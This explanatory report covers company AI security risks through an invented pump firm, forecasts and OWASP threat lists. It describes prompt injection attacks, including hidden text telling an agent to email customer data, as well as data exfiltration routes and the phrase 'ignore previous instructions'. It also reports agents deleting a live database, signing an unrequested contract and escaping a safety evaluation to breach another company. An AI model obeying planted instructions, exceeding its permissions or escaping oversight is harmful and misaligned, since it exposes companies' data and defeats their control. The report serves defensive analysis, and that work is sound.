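# Security risks of generative and agentic AI in companies: expected breaches and what incident reviews have found

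## What organisations have deployed, and what counts as an AI-related breach

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code in response to a request. Agentic AI uses the same kind of model to take actions, such as sending an email rather than only drafting it. Companies began giving staff generative tools in large numbers in 2023, after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and from 2025 many also began using agents on their mail, code and customer records. The security risk is that a company's data could leak, change or disappear, either because someone attacks the system or because it fails on its own. How much a company has at risk depends largely on what it has connected to the model.

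### Three stages of deployment

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes text as input and produces a plausible continuation. It cannot open a file or send a message on its own. Ordinary software around the model controls what goes into the input and what happens to the output, and the three stages of deployment differ almost entirely in that software.

Fennick Pumps, an invented company, has 300 employees and sells pump parts to farms and water utilities. In 2023 it buys a chat assistant, which sales staff use to improve their letters. The assistant can't access company records, but everything staff paste into it goes to the vendor's servers, so a clerk who pastes in the customer list to have it sorted has sent the list outside the company. If the clerk uses a private account on a service Fennick never approved, the service is shadow AI, meaning an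 AI tool that employees use for work without the organisation's approval. Fennick then has no contract with that service's vendor and no log of what was sent.

In 2024 Fennick adds retrieval, which means fetching company documents for the model to use in its answers. When an employee asks about the warranty terms for a utility in the north, the software searches the contracts, manuals and shared mailboxes, then sends the model the question and the passages that seem most relevant. The search software, rather than staff, now chooses which documents the model is given, and some of them, such as a supplier's email, come from people outside the company.

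In 2025 Fennick sets up an agent to handle complaints. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as reading mail, querying a database or running a shell command. The software gives the model the complaint and a list of tools, and the model outputs the name of a tool, such as the order lookup, and an order number. The software runs the lookup, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. The model may next call the refund function and then the mail function, a sequence that nobody at Fennick specified in advance. The loop ends when the model produces an output with no tool call.

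Fennick's developers build only some of the agent's connections themselves. Many tools come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language-model applications to tools and data that other parties publish. The agent's software reaches the customer database, which a supplier hosts, with an OAuth token, a stored credential that lets one application use another on a customer's behalf without a password. A thief who copies the token can often use it too, until it expires or someone revokes it. The agent also has its own account in the mail system. Accounts and credentials like these, which belong to software rather than a person, are called machine identities.

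| Stage at Fennick | Can read | Can change | Can send out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant (2023) | What an employee types or pastes | Nothing | Pasted text, to the vendor |
| Assistant with retrieval (2024) | Contracts, manuals and shared mailboxes, including messages from outsiders | Nothing | Retrieved passages, to the vendor; answers, to whichever employee asks |
| Agent with tools (2025) | All of that, plus live orders, customer records and web pages | Orders, refunds, customer records, files | Email to anyone; requests to other companies' systems |

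The assistants in the last row can act, so their mistakes can include an email already sent, a file already shared or a contract already made, as well as a wrong answer. Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, made this point in advice to consumers in October 2026, which OKDIARIO's *Protección de Datos cuenta el caso de un usuario que dejó vender* summarises.

### How many companies have got how far

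Chat assistants are still the most widespread of these systems. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Forty-seven percent said their organisation was scaling chatbots, the phase after experiments and pilots. At organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% of respondents reported scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share was 22%, about the same as a year earlier. Use of agents within any single function was lower, at 12% or less across the whole sample. A large firm can count as scaling agents even if only one department does so.

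Definitions of "agent" also vary. Tinkoff and colleagues asked about systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. The AEPD's *Inteligencia artificial agéntica desde la perspectiva de protección de datos* (2026), a guide for organisations that process personal data, opens by defining an agent much more loosely, as an AI system that uses language models to fulfil an objective. Fennick's 2024 retrieval assistant would arguably meet the AEPD's definition, although it can't change anything.

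The U.S. Census Bureau surveys a far broader group of firms, most of them small, and asks whether the business used AI in the past two weeks. According to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of businesses said yes in the surveys from December 2025 to early May 2026, as did 37% of those with at least 250 employees. Both figures have since risen. Kent Applied, a healthcare consultancy, charts the Bureau's data in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which shows 24.6% of all US businesses using AI in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026. For firms with 250 or more employees, Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) gives an average of 40.7% over six surveys, based on the Bureau's 22 October release. These figures can't be compared directly with the Bureau's older series because the question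 has changed. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI "in any business function", which covers much more.

The Census figures are much lower than those from McKinsey's survey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents report regular AI use somewhere in their organisation. Most of the gap probably comes from who answers. Over a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, while a Census percentage gives a two-person roofing firm the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts adoption around the turn of the year at 18% of firms, but at 32% when firms are weighted by employment. A measure based on payments is higher still. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026)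 reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service in September 2026.

For security, the employment-weighted number is likely more useful, since large firms hold most of the records worth stealing. But the Census Bureau's main question does not distinguish an agent that issues refunds from a chatbot that edits letters, so the answers don't show how many American firms are at Fennick's third stage.

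The same working paper gives a rough sense of how common shadow AI is. Workers used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* concludes that workers sometimes take up AI without the firm formally adopting it. This is not quite the same as shadow AI, because an employer may know about such use and not mind. The survey also relies on what firms report, so it presumably misses use that staff conceal.

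### Vulnerability, incident, breach

News reports often use these three words interchangeably, which causes much of the disagreement about how dangerous company AI has been.

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit. Many vulnerabilities receive an identifier in a public register, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and a flaw can be listed there for years without causing harm. An incident is an event in which something happened to or through a real system that caused harm or threatened to. A breach is an incident in which unauthorised people obtain data, or data is altered or lost.

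A breach can involve data being altered or lost, although people tend to take the word to mean a leak. For June 2026, the AEPD (2026) lists 418 breaches of confidentiality, 108 of availability (the organisation could no longer get at the data) and 20 of integrity (someone or something had changed the data). If Fennick's agent wiped the customer database, Fennick would have a breach even if no outsider had seen any of the data.

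An AI-assisted campaign against the European Commission's systems illustrates the difference between an incident and a breach. The Commission detected the campaign on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it four days later. On 19 November a spokesman told reporters that the investigation had so far found no evidence of a data leak affecting the Commission's staff as a whole, according to La Opinión's *Comisión Europea sufrió una serie de ciberataques asistidos por Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). By that account, the campaign was an incident but was not then known to be a breach.

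Specialists differ on what counts as an AI incident. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a proposal for how to report security incidents that involve agents, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) start from the OECD's definition, under which an AI incident is an event involving an AI system in which harm occurred. They note that other definitions also include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. A catalogue that includes near misses will be longer than one that excludes them, even if both cover the same companies.

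### Four roles for AI in a breach

If Fennick's customer list ended up with a competitor, AI could have played any of four roles, each of which needs a different remedy.

An AI-related breach may involve an attack on the AI system itself. For example, a stranger sends a complaint that includes an instruction to attach the customer list to the reply, and the AI agent does so.

The system may have caused the harm without an attacker. For example, an employee might ask the agent to send a price list to a customer that competes with Fennick in one region, and the agent attaches the wrong file. The best-known real case is from July 2025, when a Replit coding agent deleted a live database. OKDIARIO retells a smaller case from the AEPD's consumer advice. A man asked his AI assistant to sell something for him and pressed "always allow", thinking it would still check with him before accepting an offer.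 It closed the deal and gave his address to the buyer, who turned up at his door.

A breach may occur because a person acted on the system's output. For example, an employee asks the chat assistant how to share a folder with one client, gets instructions that open the folder to anyone with the link, and follows them. The assistant had no access to the folder, so a review of its permissions would find nothing wrong.

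AI may also be incidental to an ordinary theft. A thief steals the OAuth token that connects the assistant to the customer database and copies the list through the database's normal interface, without sending the model anything. The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025, in which intruders used tokens from a sales chat product to copy its customers' records, come close to this. "Incidental" may slightly understate AI's role there, because although the model did nothing in the theft, the tokens existed only because the customers had connected the chat product to their records.

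Published totals differ largely because they count incidents in which AI played different roles. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish between security (protecting the AI system from malicious outsiders) and safety (protecting outsiders from the AI system), and their reporting scheme is designed for security incidents. It would exclude the case of the agent that attached the wrong file, while the OECD's definition would include it. They also plot four counts together, any of which could appear in a headline as the number of AI incidents: all incidents in the OECD's monitor, those that involve agents, those tied to a registered vulnerability, and those with an AI-security label.

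Breach figures can also differ in whether they count incidents or notifications, because one incident can produce many notifications. The AEPD received 4,556 breach notifications between January and August 2026, up from 1,728 in the same months of 2025, according to Telecinco's *La AEPD recibe más de 3.000 notificaciones de brechas de datos personales* (2026). Part of the increase came from suppliers. In March, the agency found that an incident at one data processor had caused breaches at many of the organisations it served.

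### When the agent belongs to the attacker

This section covers the security risks that come from an organisation's own AI systems and those of its suppliers. Criminals' use of AI is a separate problem, which a company can face without having deployed any AI. A case from Spain shows the difference.

On 14 September 2026 the AEPD announced that it had received its first notification of a personal data breach reportedly carried out by an AI agent. According to the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, the agent used a well-known language model. It first looked for weaknesses in generic files and logged in successfully. It then searched the application for flaws on its own and found one that let it modify personal data and access invoices. In the classification above, this is a breach of both confidentiality and integrity.

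English-language coverage focused on the agent, and Markovic (2026), in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, describes it as acting on its own. Spain's data protection agency wrote more cautiously that a third party had apparently used the agent to link the phases of an attack. Infobae's *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos analiza un posible ataque ejecutado* (2026) adds that a person chose the target and started the tool. The agent exploited weaknesses in the victim's application, and none of these accounts describes an AI system on the victim's side. Fixing those weaknesses might have stopped the attack, but removing permissions from the company's own AI assistants, if it had any, would not have.

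The evidence for the case is also limited. The AEPD warned that its information came from the affected organisation's notification and still needed analysis, and that one notification does not establish a trend. It added that the use of a particular model does not mean that anyone had compromised the model or its provider. Neither the company nor the model has been named publicly. Infobae points out that this is the first such notification the agency has received, but not necessarily the first such attack in Spain.

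Whether a breach is an outside attack or harm done by a company's own system depends on whose agent it is, and one event can be both for different companies. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed a breach by an agent that, as Markovic recounts, had broken out of an internal safety evaluation at OpenAI. Hugging Face was attacked from outside, much as in the Spanish case, while OpenAI's own system had done the harm.

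## Why connecting a language model to company systems widens exposure

Fennick's complaints agent can do far more damage than its 2023 chat assistant, even if both run on the same model, partly because the agent can reach more of the company's systems. The rest of the difference comes from how text gets to the model, whose permissions the software uses, where it stores credentials and how fast it acts. Security engineers can work out most of this before anything goes wrong. This tells them how a breach could happen, but not how often breaches happen that way.

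### Instructions and data in one stream

Along with the complaint and the list of tools, Fennick's software gives the model the developers' instructions and perhaps some older emails from the same customer. A person reading this input could tell that the instructions came from Fennick and the complaint from a stranger. The model receives it all as one long sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts which token comes next.

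Suppose a complaint about a leaking pump ends with a line of white text on a white background that tells the assistant to look up Fennick's ten largest customers and include their details in the reply. The model may treat the line as part of the complaint and not act on it, or it may output a call to the customer database. The second case would be a prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that an attacker has placed in content it reads.

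The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when most people assumed that the attacker would be the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an outsider could attack remotely by leaving instructions where the software was likely to fetch them. They called this indirect prompt injection and tried it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, and on applications they had built. Bing Chat could read whatever page was open in the Edge browser, and text on the page affected the model even if the user couldn't see it. An attacker could also email instructions to an assistant that processes mail automatically, or hide them in a public code library that a coding assistant draws on. The planted text can be short, because it may only tell the model to fetch longer instructions from elsewhere.

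If an agent keeps notes between sessions, an injected instruction that gets into them can come back in a later session as part of the agent's own records. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent security, treats this as a separate design flaw, because deleting the email that carried the instruction no longer removes it.

Web developers faced a similar problem with SQL, the language many websites use to query their databases. An attacker could type a fragment of SQL into a form and have the database run it. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that language models may never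 get an equivalent fix. Unlike a database, a model has no built-in distinction between a command and a value, because it only predicts what follows from the text it is given.

Developers can make prompt injection harder by training models to prioritize the developers' instructions, marking outside text as data, or scanning for suspicious content. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" does little, because an attacker can reword the request. David C recommends the other measures but says they only make an attack less likely to succeed, and he advises companies to distrust any product whose seller claims it can stop prompt injection.

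### An assistant with more access than its user

An agent's permissions determine how much a stranger can gain by steering it, or an employee by asking it for something improper. In both cases the agent is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned that file's name told the compiler to write debugging output to it. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which covered the whole directory, and let it overwrite the billing records.

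At Fennick, a customer service clerk is allowed to use three systems: orders, shipping and the parts catalogue. The assistant has its own account, which the IT department cleared for ten systems, including payroll, because buyers, sales staff and the finance team also use the assistant. If the clerk asks the assistant what her manager earns, the payroll system checks the assistant's account rather than hers and returns the figure. The developers can instruct the model to refuse such questions, but the instruction is only text in the model's input, and a persistent clerk may get around it.

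Fennick could give the assistant only the permissions of whoever is asking, which would bring the clerk back to three systems. But when she asks it to handle an email from outside, text in the email could still direct the assistant to those three. David C relays a stricter rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The table shows how many systems each choice leaves open.

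| Whose text the model follows | Assistant uses its own account | Assistant uses the clerk's permissions | Assistant drops to the text's author |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| A stranger's, in an email the clerk opens | 10 | 3 | 0 |

An agent that can't open the order system while it reads a complaint can't settle the complaint. Fennick could split the job so that the model reads the email and outputs only an order number, which ordinary code then looks up. This would work for a late delivery but not for a long dispute about a warranty.

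Confused deputies become more dangerous when other software relies on them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five other national cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker who takes over one minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs record these actions under the agent's trusted name, so the company is slow to notice. In another scenario, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, which the agent has permission to delete but the insider does not.

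### Private data, outside text and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, advised people who connect tools themselves to avoid combining all three, because nobody knew a reliable way to stop a model from following planted instructions.

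Data can leave a system in ways that are easy to overlook. Fennick's 2024 retrieval assistant can't send email, but suppose its chat window displays images from the web. An injected instruction could make the model write an image address that contains a price from a confidential contract. When the employee's browser requests the image, the attacker's server records the address, including the price. A link containing the price would also send it to the attacker if the employee clicked it. So Fennick may have met all three conditions a year before it had an agent. The best-known demonstrated attack of this general kind is EchoLeak, in which researchers got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

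Willison notes that vendors usually respond to such findings by closing the route through which data can leave, for example by blocking the images. That protects the vendor's own product. But if Fennick uses MCP to connect a mail tool from one publisher and a web tool from another, the dangerous combination exists only at Fennick, and neither publisher has had any reason to test it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's observation into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve the agent's actions. The rule is broader than Willison's statement because it includes changing state, so it also covers attacks in which no data leaves the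 company, such as getting Fennick's agent to issue a fraudulent refund.

Fennick has three options under the rule. The agent could handle messages only from trusted senders, but then it would be no use for complaints. It could work without customer records, but that would be little more useful. Or it could read everything and draft replies and refunds for a clerk to approve. The third is the obvious choice, but approving the drafts would take up part of the time the agent was supposed to save.

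Meta also notes that the rule doesn't cover users who approve warnings without reading them, or agents that make harmful mistakes with no attacker involved.

### Many credentials in one place

The assistant needs credentials for each of the ten systems it uses. Before Fennick had the assistant, these credentials were spread among employees, and a thief who stole the clerk's password got into three systems. Now the assistant's server holds OAuth tokens for all ten. The filters and instructions around the model won't stop a thief who copies those tokens and uses them to access the databases directly.

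A vendor that runs the assistant for many customers holds more access tokens than a company that runs its own. A vendor with 200 customers, each with ten connections, holds 2,000 tokens. The Salesloft Drift thefts began with tokens that a vendor held for its customers.

The damage from such a theft depends a lot on how long the tokens last. A token with no expiry date may work until someone revokes it. ASD's ACSC and the other agencies warn especially about keys that never change or that several agents share. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials that each cover one task and one system. It also warns that stopping an agent's task may leave valid tokens behind, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way, so a company responding to a theft has to do both.

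A well-guarded credential store that issues temporary tokens is probably safer than ten passwords in ten employees' spreadsheets, and it lets Fennick cut off access from one place. The danger comes from keeping permanent credentials in a store that the company set up for convenience and doesn't monitor.

### Actions faster than review

An AI agent may carry on with a strange request where a clerk or conventional software would have stopped. A clerk can ask a colleague, and conventional software stops when an input falls outside its rules. OpenAI describes agents as lying between the two, since they interpret new information and choose among tools as a person would, but at the speed of software.

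Say Fennick's agent handles 200 complaints a day and makes five tool calls for each. At 30 seconds per call, a person would need more than eight hours to check all 1,000, and would probably not be very careful by the 900th. If Fennick required approval only for refunds and outgoing emails, say 250 a day, checking would take about two hours. OpenAI suggests looking at the worst outcome an agent can complete before someone else has to make a decision. By that measure, sending a file matters much more than looking up an order. But some reads matter too, because approving the final email doesn't undo an earlier disclosure, such as one to a web service the agent consulted.

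Products are moving towards less human review. Willison noted that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for several paid plans. In this mode, automated checks replace most of the user's approvals. These checks can keep up with the agent and may well work better than a tired person who clicks "yes" every time, but they can also miss an attack.

### Repeated attempts

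Willison complains that vendors advertise protective filters as catching 95% of attacks, which in web security is "very much a failing grade". That rate is too low because attackers can try again, and sending another email takes almost no effort.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If an injected instruction works against Fennick's agent 1% of the time, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance reaches about 50% after 69 attempts. A safeguard that cut the success rate to 0.1% would lower the chance over 300 attempts to 26%, but about 3,000 attempts would bring it back to 95%. The 1% is illustrative. Measured rates come from controlled experiments on particular models and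 attacks.

Attempts on a real system are unlikely to be independent. If an attack fails because of how Fennick has set up its agent, sending the same attack again will probably fail too. Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of success against one company in ten, and no chance against the other nine. An attacker who doesn't know which kind Fennick is still has a 1% chance on the first try. But after 300 tries, his chance of any success is only about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that Fennick is one of the companies that resist every attempt. Across all the companies, he can still expect an average of three successes per 300 attempts, but all of them will be against the vulnerable ones.

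Attackers also learn from failure, and David C expects that they will usually have to refine an attack before it works. If the chance of success started at 1% and rose by a tenth of a percentage point after every failure, 68 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Defenders can learn too, because failed attempts often leave traces such as rejected tool calls. If Fennick noticed these and shut the attacker out after 20 attempts at a constant 1%, the chance of a success would be 18%. A company can therefore gain more from logging failed calls and having someone review them than from a slightly better filter.

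### How haste makes each of these worse

If Fennick's managers wanted the complaints agent running in two weeks, the developer might connect it to the order system with narrow permissions, get an error, widen them, get another error, and finally choose the administrator setting because it works, then never go back to narrow it. In the purchasing agent example from ASD's ACSC and its co-authors, the company grants broad access "to reduce friction" and checks the permissions only once, at launch. Broad defaults give a confused deputy more power. They also make an agent more likely to have private data, outside text and a way to send data out together, because leaving one of them off takes effort.

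Two weeks is enough time to test whether the agent can answer complaints, but not whether someone could take control of it through a hostile complaint. OpenAI recommends testing tools in combination, because a tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends messages may each be acceptable alone but not when one agent has both. Tests done before launch can also go out of date, since an update can give a read-only connector the ability to change records.

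A company in a hurry also tends not to keep a list of its agents. Fennick may have tried three agents before choosing one, and the access tokens for the other two may still work. Without a list, nobody would know to revoke those tokens after a theft. If a sales team had set up its own agent and left it running, nobody would review what it did.

Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that companies were adding models to products faster than they were adding safeguards. David C fears a repeat of SQL injection. People first described that attack in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites that had done little to protect it. It took a decade of leaks to produce better defaults. This is an argument from analogy, and neither source compares companies that hurried with companies that did not.

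Going slowly has risks too. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the adoption of agents, warns that staff turn to less governed tools when controls get in the way of legitimate work. If Fennick's approved agent took a year to arrive, some of the sales staff would probably be using unapproved AI tools by then.

### Whether the risk is new

Many security specialists would say that none of this needs a new theory. Hardy's compiler destroyed a billing file without any AI. The principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires, goes back at least to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, which Xu and colleagues cite. Shared accounts, forgotten keys and untested software are older than language models. Least privilege also works regardless of why a program misbehaves, so Fennick can rely on it without understanding language models. If Fennick's agent can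 only read orders, an attacker who controls it completely still can't use it to open payroll.

Attackers' behaviour so far also supports this view. Pustozerova and colleagues report that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers to sophisticated attacks on models, although the studies they cite on these preferences date from 2023 and 2024, before most companies had agents to attack. They also report that documented operational incidents are still fairly few, and that the features that set agents apart from other AI systems are matters of degree. *Authenticated Agent Doesn’t Mean It’s Aligned* (2026), a commentary by an adviser to a company that sells agent security, partly supports the view despite the writer's reason to stress novelty, calling the Drift case "fundamentally OAuth token theft". The six agencies also tell organisations to handle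 AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline.

A permission check can pass even when the model chooses the wrong action. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent can't process invoices without the service, so it tries to renew the subscription. The vendor is on the approved list, the amount is under the limit and the agent's credential is valid. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

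Defenders of the older view can fairly say that the permission was too broad, and that the company should have separated paying invoices from taking on new commitments. OpenAI's own remedy, a separate approval for new commitments, is a form of access control. But a company can narrow permissions only so far. Fennick's agent has to be able to issue refunds, and whether a refund is right depends on what the complaint says. If Fennick could write down in advance exactly which complaints deserve a refund, ordinary software could do the job.

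Companies have always had this problem with people. A clerk who may issue refunds can issue one to a friend, so companies set spending limits and require second signatures. Those measures work fairly well for agents too, but Hardy's own remedy works less well. He proposed that a program should hold a separate capability for each purpose, a kind of key that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The compiler would use its own key to write statistics and the user's key to write debugging output. This works because the compiler's programmer knows which purpose each line of code serves. A model reads Fennick's instructions and a stranger's email as one text, so there is no dependable record of which of them led to a given tool call, and no sure way to pick the right key.

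David C similarly argues that developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so they can only reduce the chance of confusion and the harm it causes. The old security principles still provide most of the protection because they limit what a confused agent can do, but they can't ensure that everything it does within that limit is what the company wanted. He suggests that a task may not be a good one for a language model if the company could not tolerate the harm that remains possible.

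## What practitioners expected: forecasts and lists of threats

Reasoning about design doesn't tell Fennick which breach to prepare for first. Security practitioners have tried to answer that question with ranked lists of threats, and research firms have published forecasts with dates and percentages. The lists have held up better, mainly because most of the forecasts are too vague to check.

### Six kinds of breach

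Most of the warnings describe one of six events. The table gives an example of each at Fennick and lists the closest entries from the Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, which OWASP (2025) published in December 2025. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of software risks.

| Expected breach | Example at Fennick | Closest entries, with their rank |
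|---|---|---|
| An employee discloses data to an outside tool | A clerk pastes the customer list into a private chat account | None |
| Someone manipulates an assistant into leaking data | Hidden text in a complaint makes the agent email a contract to a stranger | Agent Goal Hijack (1), Memory and Context Poisoning (6) |
| Someone abuses an agent's excessive permissions | A clerk gets payroll figures through the assistant's account | Tool Misuse and Exploitation (2), Identity and Privilege Abuse (3) |
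| An attacker compromises a supplier or component | An update to an MCP mail tool copies every message to a thief | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (4) |
| An agent does damage with no attacker | The agent deletes live orders while clearing out old ones | Cascading Failures (8), Rogue Agents (10), part of Tool Misuse (2) |
| The application around the model has an ordinary software flaw | Changing a number in the chat page's web address opens another customer's conversation | Parts of Unexpected Code Execution (5) and Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (7) |

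The first row has no match because the list covers what agents do, and in that row a person discloses the information. OWASP covers that case under sensitive information disclosure in a separate list for language-model applications.

Accidental damage is hard to place on the OWASP list. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), by a member of the list's review board, quotes its definition of rogue agents as "malicious or compromised AI agents" that depart from their intended function. An agent that deletes the wrong orders by mistake is neither malicious nor compromised. Yet Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, illustrate the entry with the Replit agent, which deleted a live database without having been attacked. The definition of tool misuse fits such cases better because it covers an agent that stays within its permissions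 but uses a legitimate tool unsafely. A company using the list would find accidents under three headings, all of which also cover attacks.

The ninth entry, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, doesn't fit any row well. Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, gives an example in *Agentic Security*. An attacker plants a false entry in an assistant's memory, the assistant tells a finance employee that a supplier payment has passed the policy checks, and the employee approves the fraudulent payment. The attacker manipulates an assistant, as in the second row, but here the company loses money, and a person sends it.

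### How OWASP compiled its lists

More than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology suppliers contributed to the agentic list over more than a year, according to OWASP (2025). A review board then evaluated the list. Its members came from organisations including NIST (the US standards institute), the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Zenity, which sells security for agents. Sotiropoulos adds that the wider consultation included Airbus, JPMorgan and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

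The consultation was broad, but the ranking still rests on judgement. Neither the press release nor the post by Sotiropoulos and colleagues explains how contributors decided the order, so third place may not mean third most frequent.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten risks "are not theoretical" and name a case for six of them. Replit's agent did real damage, while EchoLeak and the AutoGPT case were demonstrations by researchers. Sotiropoulos credits the AutoGPT demonstration to the firm Positive Security. AutoGPT, an early agent program, visited a web page that the researchers controlled and followed the instructions on it. It ran their commands, which then broke out of the container meant to isolate them from the host computer.

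The only evidence for cascading failures is a scenario in which a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, other agents accept the alert, and together they shut down parts of the company's own network. This could well happen, but a scenario is weaker evidence than an actual incident, such as a deleted database.

In August 2026, OWASP revised its list for language-model applications and, for the first time, checked the practitioners' vote against records of what had gone wrong. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells application security, reports that the vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the records for one quarter. OWASP collected 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

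The vote and the records were fairly consistent on sensitive information disclosure, which stayed in second place, and on excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom to act than it needs for its job.

Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but on incident records alone it would not have made the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

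That may be true, but the low count could have other explanations. Attackers may prefer easier methods, as the findings of Pustozerova and colleagues suggest. Victims may also not notice that a planted instruction caused a leak. To tell these explanations apart, OWASP would need something like a count of blocked attempts, or a comparison between companies that defend against injection and companies that don't. If it treats a high count as proof of danger but explains a low one by good defence, no count would lead it to rank prompt injection lower.

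The records also have limits. According to ReversingLabs, another security vendor, the project's founder, Steve Wilson, said they came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. OWASP calls them all incidents, but many are presumably only vulnerabilities. Such a database can list a faulty MCP server, but it may never list a hidden instruction that works only because of how Fennick combined two sound products, since neither product has a flaw to register.

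Misinformation, meaning false but credible output, showed the opposite pattern. Invicti reports that it ranked near the bottom in the practitioners' vote and near the top in the records, the widest gap on the list. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking, so misinformation finished seventh. The gap between the vote and the records deserves more attention. Practitioners spend their days thinking about attackers and seem to have underrated the harm a model can do by being wrong.

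### Gartner's percentages

Gartner, a research and advisory firm that sells mainly to technology executives, predicted in October 2024 that by 2028 "25% of enterprise breaches will be traced back to AI agent abuse", by outsiders and malicious insiders (Gartner, 2024). In February 2025 it predicted that improper use of generative AI across borders would cause more than 40% of AI-related data breaches by 2027 (Gartner, 2025). An employee typing confidential text into a tool hosted in an unknown country would be an example.

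In March, Gartner (2026) expected half of all corporate incident-response effort to go to incidents "involving custom-built AI-driven applications" by 2028. In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 a quarter of companies' generative AI applications would have "at least five minor security incidents per year", up from 9% in 2025. It also expected 15% of applications to have at least one major incident a year by 2029, up from 3% in 2025.

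| Forecast | Starting figure | Left undefined | What scoring it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent abuse: 25% of breaches by 2028 | None | "Abuse", and whose agent counts | Causes of a representative sample of breaches |
| Cross-border use: over 40% of AI-related breaches by 2027 | None | Which breaches are AI-related | The same, plus where each tool processed the data |
| Custom AI applications: 50% of response effort by 2028 | None | "Effort" and "involving" | Time sheets from many response teams |
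| Five minor incidents a year: 25% of applications by 2028 | 9% in 2025 | "Minor" | Incident logs from a sample of applications |
| One major incident a year: 15% of applications by 2029 | 3% in 2025 | "Major" | The same logs |

None of the four press releases describes a method. Gartner's longer reports may describe one, but only paying clients can get them, so outsiders can't check the numbers.

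The April forecast comes closest to being testable, because it starts from a figure for 2025. But the result depends almost entirely on what "minor" means. Suppose Fennick's agent receives five complaints with hidden instructions in a year and ignores them all. The agent would count toward the forecast if a blocked attempt is a minor incident, and so would many other applications that read mail from strangers. It would not count if an incident requires data to reach the wrong person. Better logging would also raise the number, even if security had not worsened.

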